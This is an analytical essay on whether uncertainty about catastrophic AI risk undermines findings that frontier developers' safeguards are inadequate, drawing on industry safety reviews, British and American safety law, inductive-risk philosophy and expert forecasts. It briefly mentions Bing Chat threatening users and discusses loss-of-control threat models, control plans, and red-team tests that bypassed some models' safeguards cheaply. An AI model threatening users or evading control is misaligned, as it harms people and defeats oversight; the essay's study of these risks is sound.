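# Whether uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk rules out a finding that safeguards are inadequate

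## The finding of inadequate safeguards and the objection from uncertainty

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safeguards are measures that aim to prevent or limit harm from these models, including security against theft of the model, testing before release, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who gets access. Several groups outside the companies have reviewed these measures and concluded that, across the industry, they do not protect the public well enough against catastrophe.

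An important objection is that it is too early to find the safeguards inadequate. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, nobody has confirmed how one might happen, and the testing of models is still at an early stage. On this view, a reviewer who calls the safeguards inadequate is claiming knowledge that nobody yet has.

### The catastrophes in question

The developers' own policies mostly deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The worry about weapons is that a model could help someone cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them and those people cannot stop or correct them.

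The cyber danger is the least speculative. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly all the major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. The catastrophe developers worry about goes beyond finding flaws. Meta's policy, for instance, describes a model that breaks into a well-defended corporate network with no human help and then holds it to ransom or steals its most valuable data.

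Some companies have put figures on what they count as severe harm. OpenAI defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collects these definitions and notes that neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept.

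### A standard from the coal mines

Calling a safeguard inadequate means comparing it with a standard, and AI does not yet have a settled one. British safety law has a long-established standard that grew out of mining. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every "travelling road", an underground passage that miners use to get about. After the side of one such road fell and killed a miner, his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the country's nationalised pits. The Court of Appeal decided the case in 1949. According to CASCAIDr's note on *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability under the Act only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach.

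Lord Justice Asquith explained in *Edwards v National Coal Board* that "reasonably practicable" requires less than everything physically possible. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. If there is a "gross disproportion" between them, so that the risk is insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner may leave the measure out.

The word "gross" in the British standard means that a firm may have to pay for a safeguard even when the cost exceeds the benefit, which is where an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would let it stop. The larger the risk, the larger the excess it must bear. *ALARP "at a glance"* ("as low as reasonably practicable"), guidance for inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme cases. A firm may refuse to spend £1 million to save five workers from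 bruised knees, but it must spend that sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most decisions fall somewhere in between, and HSE concedes that no simple formula settles them.

In most workplaces, though, inspectors compare what a firm does with good practice, so nobody does this weighing afresh. Good practice means the measures that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a given hazard. It is a minimum, and a duty-holder (the person or company legally responsible for the risk) can depart from it only by showing that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. If a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow whatever existing practice applies and then ask what more it could do, with a presumption in favour of doing it.

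HSE also gives its inspectors a warning that is relevant to AI. A stricter standard does not become compulsory for all employers just because a few adopt it. Those few may want to be the best, or may have made a deal with their staff. Inspectors should not enforce the standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

### The AI Safety Index

Two reviews of the frontier developers go into the most detail. The broader one is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition came out in July 2026.

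The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material such as company policies, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five returned. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades, each in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute did not assign fixed weights to the indicators, so a reviewer could base a grade on one glaring gap. It averaged the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so an outsider cannot tell whether a D+ reflects agreement or disagreement among the reviewers.

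| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The existential safety domain covers a company's preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities: its strategy for controlling them, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. It was the industry's weakest domain. The institute's summary gives the top grade as C-, but its table shows no grade above D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

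Some of the reasons for the grades are specific. No company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, on the flagship model under review. Almost no company had obtained a properly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the company was already using the model widely internally. The lack of independent review may soon change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

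The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped an earlier commitment to pause if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's updated policy allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Google DeepMind in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and reviewers judged that Meta had backslid too. At around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China and the United States, all stopped together on identical and verifiable terms.

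This is probably the part of the index that is hardest to dispute. Anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a policy, whereas the letter grades depend on the judgement of seven people, whom critics are most likely to challenge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models like its own, which customers can download, adapt and fit with their own safety controls. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

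The most damaging limitation, which the Future of Life Institute concedes, is that it relies mainly on public information and so has difficulty telling a company that does little from one that discloses little. A low grade therefore partly reflects a lack of disclosure. For example, the institute could not assess how much each developer spends on protecting its model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy the model. It also had to take companies' official reports as true.

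### SaferAI's scoring of the companies' policies

The narrower review looks only at frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 companies that published such frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They gave each company a score from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and published the passage behind each score along with their reasoning. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

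The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers trying to bypass them.

A low score against nuclear power might only show that AI is a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational. So they also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It was 51%, almost three times the median. The gap between ceiling and median is widest in risk governance (who decides, who checks, who can object), at 75% against 20%, and narrowest in risk analysis, at 28% against 17%. One explanation they suggest is that AI companies can borrow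 governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

The peer ceiling is good evidence that stronger commitments are possible, since some competitor has already written each of them down. It does not show that they are compulsory in the British sense, given HSE's warning about standards that only a few firms have adopted. It also measures written commitments rather than working safeguards, because Stelling and colleagues could check whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good. A company with strong practices and sparse paperwork would score too low. A company's practices can also fall short of its paperwork, as when xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report.

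Two other facts affect how far readers can rely on these figures. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third with 24%. The Anthropic score applies to a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The two reviews also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain, although its own panel did the grading. Their agreement that the industry falls short is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. The reviews do differ on details. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta a point above Google DeepMind, largely because Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm might occur, while the institute's panel ranked Google DeepMind higher.

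SaferAI graded documents, and the institute graded documents, survey answers, benchmark results and reported incidents. Neither group estimated how likely a catastrophe is. They also didn't measure catastrophes averted, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

### The objection

That missing estimate is where the objection starts. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. A verdict that safeguards are inadequate needs a sound estimate of the risk that they should control.
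2. Experts dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe.
3. Nobody has validated the threat models, the step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm.
4. The evaluations, meaning the structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold, are immature.
5. So the verdict of inadequacy is premature.

Cohere, which develops AI models for businesses, has made a similar argument. Russell and Krueger reject the conclusion and hold that the safeguards are already inadequate.

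Cohere makes a narrower version of the argument, to explain why it does not track certain dangers rather than to answer a critic of its safeguards. Its framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models that act autonomously or copy themselves, because studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature and "often lacking clear theoretical threat models", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the developers' frameworks, notes that Cohere's emphasizes risks in particular fields of use and does not focus solely on catastrophe. The reasoning still applies to safeguards, because research too weak to put a danger on a company's list also looks too weak to support a finding that the company guards against that danger badly.

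On the other side, Russell complains, in a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the index, that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Both men sat on the panel, so their statements restate its verdict and do not independently confirm it.

Premises 2 to 4 each challenge a different part of a risk estimate. The first part is an evaluation, which might show that a model can give accurate help with some step in making a pathogen. The second is a threat model, which would describe how that help could lead to an actual attack, given the materials, skills and intentions an attacker would also need. The third is an estimate of how often this whole sequence is likely to be completed. Doubt about any of these parts makes the final figure uncertain.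 Older industries can correct their estimates using a long record of accidents and near misses, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

If the objection is right, the finding that safeguards are inadequate is premature, but it may still be true. A person who accepts the objection is therefore no more justified in calling the safeguards adequate than in calling them inadequate.

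Without Premise 1, nothing would follow about the verdict, even if all the other premises were true. "Inadequate" can mean that the remaining risk is too high, that known and practicable measures are missing, or that the developer has not shown its safeguards to be sufficient, and it is far from obvious that all of these need the same estimate. *Edwards* may seem to support the premise, because Asquith requires the owner to determine the amount of risk before comparing it with anything.

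## Three kinds of finding and the evidence each one needs

A finding that safeguards are "inadequate" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. It can mean that the risk left after safeguards is above a tolerable level (excessive risk), that the developer has not adopted known, reasonably practicable safeguards (missing measures), or that the developer has not shown that its safeguards suffice (unproven adequacy). In Premise 1, "inadequate" refers only to the size of a risk.

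| Finding | What would establish it | What would refute it | Does it need a probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | An estimate of the remaining risk, and a limit that it exceeds | A sound estimate below the limit | Yes, or at least a figure that the probability is very unlikely to fall below |
| Missing measures | A safeguard that exists, works and costs too little to justify leaving it out | Evidence that the developer has an equivalent, that the safeguard does not work, or that its cost is grossly disproportionate | Only a rough one |
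| Unproven adequacy | A serious hazard, and a gap in the developer's evidence that it controls the hazard | The missing evidence | No, but it needs good reason to think the hazard is real |

### An unguarded machine and an uncalculated bridge

Suppose a factory runs a metal press with nothing between the operator's hands and the ram. An inspector can find a measure missing within minutes, because guards for such presses exist, work, and cost little relative to the injuries they prevent. She needs to know that people reach near the ram, but not how many injuries to expect each year. The owner could refute her by showing that the press sits in a locked cage and stops when anyone opens the door. To find the risk excessive, she would also need injury records for similar presses, the hours this one runs, and a limit to compare the estimated risk with.

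Suppose a city opens a road bridge and nobody has calculated what load it can bear. An inspector who wanted to find the risk excessive would have to do the calculations herself, and they might show that the bridge is strong enough. But she can find its safety unproven as soon as the city's engineers admit that they have no figures. If later calculations show that the bridge was strong all along, the city was lucky, but her finding was still correct when she made it.

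The findings can overlap. A city that hasn't calculated a bridge's load has not shown that the bridge is safe, and it has also left out a known and cheap precaution. One finding can also hold without the other, since a city might do every calculation that engineers know how to do and still fail to show that a bridge of radically new design is safe.

*Edwards* therefore supports only a weak version of Premise 1. Asquith's comparison requires some estimate of the size of the risk, but a rough one is often enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, list the four things that common-law courts weigh in negligence cases: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precautions cost, and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely weigh these with mathematical precision, because exact probabilities are hard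 to get, and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion. A dispute about probability matters much more when the safeguard in question is a year's halt to development than when it is an outside check of the company's tests.

A finding of unproven adequacy needs a good reason to believe in the hazard. There is such a reason for bridges, which do collapse under loads they cannot bear, but nobody thinks bakeries should have to show that their bread will not start an epidemic. For AI, some of that reason comes from the developers' own tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to write, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not wait for an estimate of how likely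 an attack was.

### The published verdicts under the three heads

The AI Safety Index contains all three kinds of finding. Most of its specific criticisms are of missing measures, such as the lack of human uplift trials and of independent review. The Future of Life Institute also reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI's procedures don't link crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. It complains that the leading companies have no credible plan for controlling far more capable systems, which is a finding of unproven adequacy. Several reviewers went further and claimed excessive risk, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI are "risking an irreversible loss of control" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

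The reviewers who made that last claim moved from one kind of finding to another. The lack of a credible plan shows that a company has not demonstrated control, but not how likely the company is to lose control, which is what experts disagree about most.

One reviewer made a similar mistake about uplift trials, calling their absence "a big threat vector". A missing trial leaves a danger unmeasured, but it doesn't itself give anyone a way to cause harm, and a trial might show that the model gives a novice very little help.

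The index also treats a lack of disclosure as failure. DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework and did not answer the survey, and both got an F for their frameworks. In its key findings, the institute then cites the overall failing grades of these two companies and xAI as evidence that "inadequate safety is a global problem". That conclusion is fair if "inadequate" means unproven, but the evidence doesn't show that the companies lack safeguards. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of information about whistleblowers at the less forthcoming companies. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there either.

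SaferAI's researchers scored the risk management measures that companies had written down, so the percentages reflect what is missing on paper. News coverage treated them as a judgment of what companies do. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), companies are "nowhere near having strong risk management practices", and a score of 100% means a company has implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

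Testing the safeguards themselves gives stronger evidence. The research organisation FAR.AI tried, under identical conditions, to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and measured what a reliable bypass would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, whereas an attacker could reliably get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Much as with the unguarded press, this difference is clear without an estimate of the annual probability of an attack. The result does not show that the risk from the two models with weaker safeguards is excessive, because an attacker who gets past them still needs materials, skill and a target.

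### *The T.J. Hooper* and the benchmark from outside

Comparing developers with one another can show which of them is worst but not that all of them are bad, because a safeguard that every company lacks does not affect the ranking. Judging the whole industry therefore requires a benchmark that is not based on its current practices.

American courts faced this problem after two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed forecasts that would have led a prudent master to take shelter in harbour. The tugs' owner could point out that only one line in the trade routinely supplied receivers.

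Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the appeal court's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He reasoned that a receiver was cheap and fairly reliable and gave the barges great protection, without estimating how often gales strike the New Jersey coast. He added that when some operators already thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others too slack.

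That last remark can be reconciled with HSE's warning that a stricter standard does not bind everybody just because a few firms adopt it. Hand did not treat adoption by one line as enough. That line's use of receivers showed that they were available and practical at sea, but he judged their value for himself. HSE also reserves the decision for itself, so in both systems somebody outside the trade examines the measure on its merits and treats the practice of the leading firms as part of the evidence.

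Everyone in Hand's day also knew what a radio did, but AI reviewers often don't know what effect a safeguard has. Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited, partly because few companies report incidents. A finding of missing measures is therefore strongest for safeguards that somebody has tested against an attacker, and weak for items like a named risk officer, whose effect on catastrophic risk nobody has measured.

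### The objection that AI has no settled benchmark

AI arguably has nothing comparable to the radios available to tugs or the decades of HSE guidance for British factories. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, before general-purpose models arrived. They find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the newer risks, and say some emerging safety practices do not fit established risk management or may even undermine it. On this view, a reviewer who rates the industry poorly is only comparing it with what the reviewer wishes it did.

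In European law, a standard that appears independent of industry custom can come to depend on it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required makers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible", taking account of the "state of the art". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that the Commission's definition of "state of the art" is vague to the point of being circular. It is unclear whether technical standards must follow the state of the art or determine it. For medical devices, the phrase has come to mean something close to current good industry practice. If the same happened in AI law, the industry would set its own test, which Hand said it may never do.

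The objection has less force against specific findings than against overall grades. Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems into those where experts lack consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where consensus exists but organisations have not acted on it. The last group already has a benchmark. General safety guidance that predates frontier AI, such as the international standards bodies' Guide 51, also applies to almost any product. Under it, makers define what a system is for, identify its likely users and set criteria for acceptable risk. A developer can do all of this without waiting for a science of AI risk, though it may be hard to do well. Ziosi and colleagues call the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier systems immature.

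FAR.AI takes its benchmark from the industry's best developers. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards consists entirely of defences that some developers already use in their products, so no company can call them impossible. The standard turns Hand's remark about slack operators into a checklist. But because it is based on existing industry practice, it cannot reveal a safeguard that every developer lacks.

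The lack of an agreed benchmark also hurts developers, because they cannot show that their safeguards are sufficient. Bengio and colleagues observe that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. So although the objection weakens a grade of D+, which rests on standards the reviewers applied with wide discretion, it strengthens a finding that adequacy is unproven.

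### How much evidence is enough

Each of these findings requires someone to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision is partly ethical. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must judge how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

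A little decision theory makes the point exact. Let *p* be the probability that a finding is true, *F* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *M* the cost of failing to act if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Here *p* is the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, not the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unnecessary disclosure rule does 1 unit of harm and the lack of a necessary one does 10. A regulator should then require disclosure once *p* passes 1/11, or about 9%. If an unnecessary ban and the lack of a necessary one each do 100 units of harm, the regulator should impose a ban only once *p* passes 50%. The same evidence could therefore justify a disclosure rule but not a ban.

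This ordering is common but not guaranteed, since the threshold depends on the ratio of the two costs. Someone who thinks that lacking a necessary ban would cost 10,000 units has a threshold of about 1% for the ban, which is lower than the threshold for disclosure. Much of the disagreement between campaigners for a ban and their critics is about these costs, so better testing would not settle it. Another reason to start with disclosure is that it produces evidence. A regulator who learns more about *p* this month can make a better decision about a ban next month, provided there is still time to act.

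Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument by showing that the same choice comes up long before anyone accepts a conclusion. In studies of the chemical dioxin, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling the borderline slides cancerous raises the risk of overly strict regulation, while calling them harmless raises the risk of overly lax regulation. Graders of AI tests face the same problem when a model gives a half-correct answer about growing a pathogen.

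In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made the classic case for keeping such values out of findings of fact. He argued that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. A batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict of "safe" could serve both purposes. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient.

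A democratic argument also supports Jeffrey's position. An expert who fears catastrophe and therefore requires less evidence for a finding, without saying so, makes a political choice for people who may not share her fear. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think judgements of acceptable risk unavoidably involve values, so they want regulators and the people affected to take part in them. They also note that companies have an interest in resolving uncertainty in whatever way lowers their costs, so leaving the judgement to developers does not keep values out either.

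Rudner seems right that somebody has to set the bar, and Jeffrey seems right that readers should be able to see where it is. The AI Safety Index makes the bar hard to see, because a single letter grade combines the evidence with the reviewer's private weights and tolerance for error. The statement that no company ran an uplift trial on its flagship model doesn't depend on those weights or that tolerance, so a reader with quite different values can use it.

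### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and scientists have had a similar argument about legislation. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he did not ask for proof of catastrophe first. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a disaster before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

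In the same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, most of them academics, argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. They proposed four milestones, including research on marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this gets the order wrong for a large class of rules. (Krueger also sat on the panel of the AI Safety Index.) They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which makes developers document, test and report. They say that limited understanding is a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but a reason to adopt process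 rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that evidence will not accumulate on its own while governments wait. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise firms not to write dangers down, because a plaintiff may later find the document. A clean record can also mislead, as the space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful launches did before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues also accuse five of Bommasani's co-authors of failing to disclose ties to companies, including Meta, that regulation might affect. Such ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong.

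Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals as a remedy. Among other things, governments could require developers to register their models, pay for independent risk assessments, monitor models after release and report incidents. Another goal would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its peers, which would give judges the kind of evidence that Hand had about radios. When they checked Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in February 2025, none had adopted that goal.

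They apply the same reasoning to rules that select models by computing power or cost, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom disliked. They concede that both are poor proxies for danger. But if the rule only requires registration, a mistake just means that some company does unnecessary paperwork, so *F* in the inductive risk argument is very small.

Casper and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that 15 duties would overburden developers. They answer that paperwork is lighter than substantive regulation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items. This answer is more convincing for those three companies than for a small one that has made no commitments. The second objection is that reporting rules would lead step by step to heavier regulation. They reply that if this happened, it would be because the reports had persuaded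 policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

A harder problem is that the two kinds of rule are not clearly separate. A requirement to publish an independent assessment is a process rule. If the developer may not release the model until the assessor has finished, the same assessment can delay the product for months, and an assessor who can block the release is close to a licensing authority. The more easily a reporting duty can be used to stop a release, the weaker the case for acting on thin evidence, because a false alarm does more harm.

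Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change from month to month, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no recommendation on what to do. The dilemma is most serious for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. It is much less serious for reporting rules, though these can entrench mistakes too. Bengio and colleagues find that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure, so a law requiring developers to report scores on a named benchmark could keep a bad test in use for years.

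The two camps have since moved closer together on rules that produce evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and co-authors argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, likewise asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the bill he had vetoed. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but leaves out the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

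## Disputed probabilities of catastrophe

Premise 2, that experts dispute the probability of an AI catastrophe, is true. How much this supports the objection depends on which catastrophe they mean, because researchers have asked about events ranging from fifty deaths to human extinction.

### What forecasters and AI researchers have estimated

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people can predict long-run risks, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that the participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind but reject its numbers as a basis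 for policy.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

The institute later brought together groups of sceptics and people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes what divided them. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to come slowly. A better test of next year's models would probably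 not settle this disagreement.

Surveys of AI researchers cover many more people, who spend about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It asked how likely human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the 1,321 answers to one version. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

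Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. So worried researchers probably did not inflate the result. But the match is a little troubling, because some people who had barely considered the question may have used 5% just to mean "unlikely".

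The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of the risk. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes an experiment in which college graduates put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2% when asked for a percentage. When they were first given examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X", the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

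Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure, probably in large part because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend such an event. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, and their answers clustered around 10%. He thinks these answers likely echo the published polls.

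### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The newest studies cover nearer dates and smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For 18 of the 24, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations" were in place.

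Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the study's scale covers very different catastrophes, including a loss of more than $100 billion, a million deaths or a worldwide collapse of democracy, and an expert could have had any of them in mind. Saeri and colleagues themselves say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

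The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. It posed the question for two different futures. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

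| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People disagree about the probability of catastrophe partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The next few years will settle the question of speed, even if other disagreements remain.

The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. In 2022 the two groups' estimates for extinction had differed by a factor of eight. xAI's threshold for severe misuse is closer to this event than to extinction, so Premise 2 is much weaker for the harms at the lower end of the developers' own policies. Individual forecasts can still differ widely when the medians are close. Forecasters most often expected such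 an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure, and a frontier developer's safeguards would not prevent all of those.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

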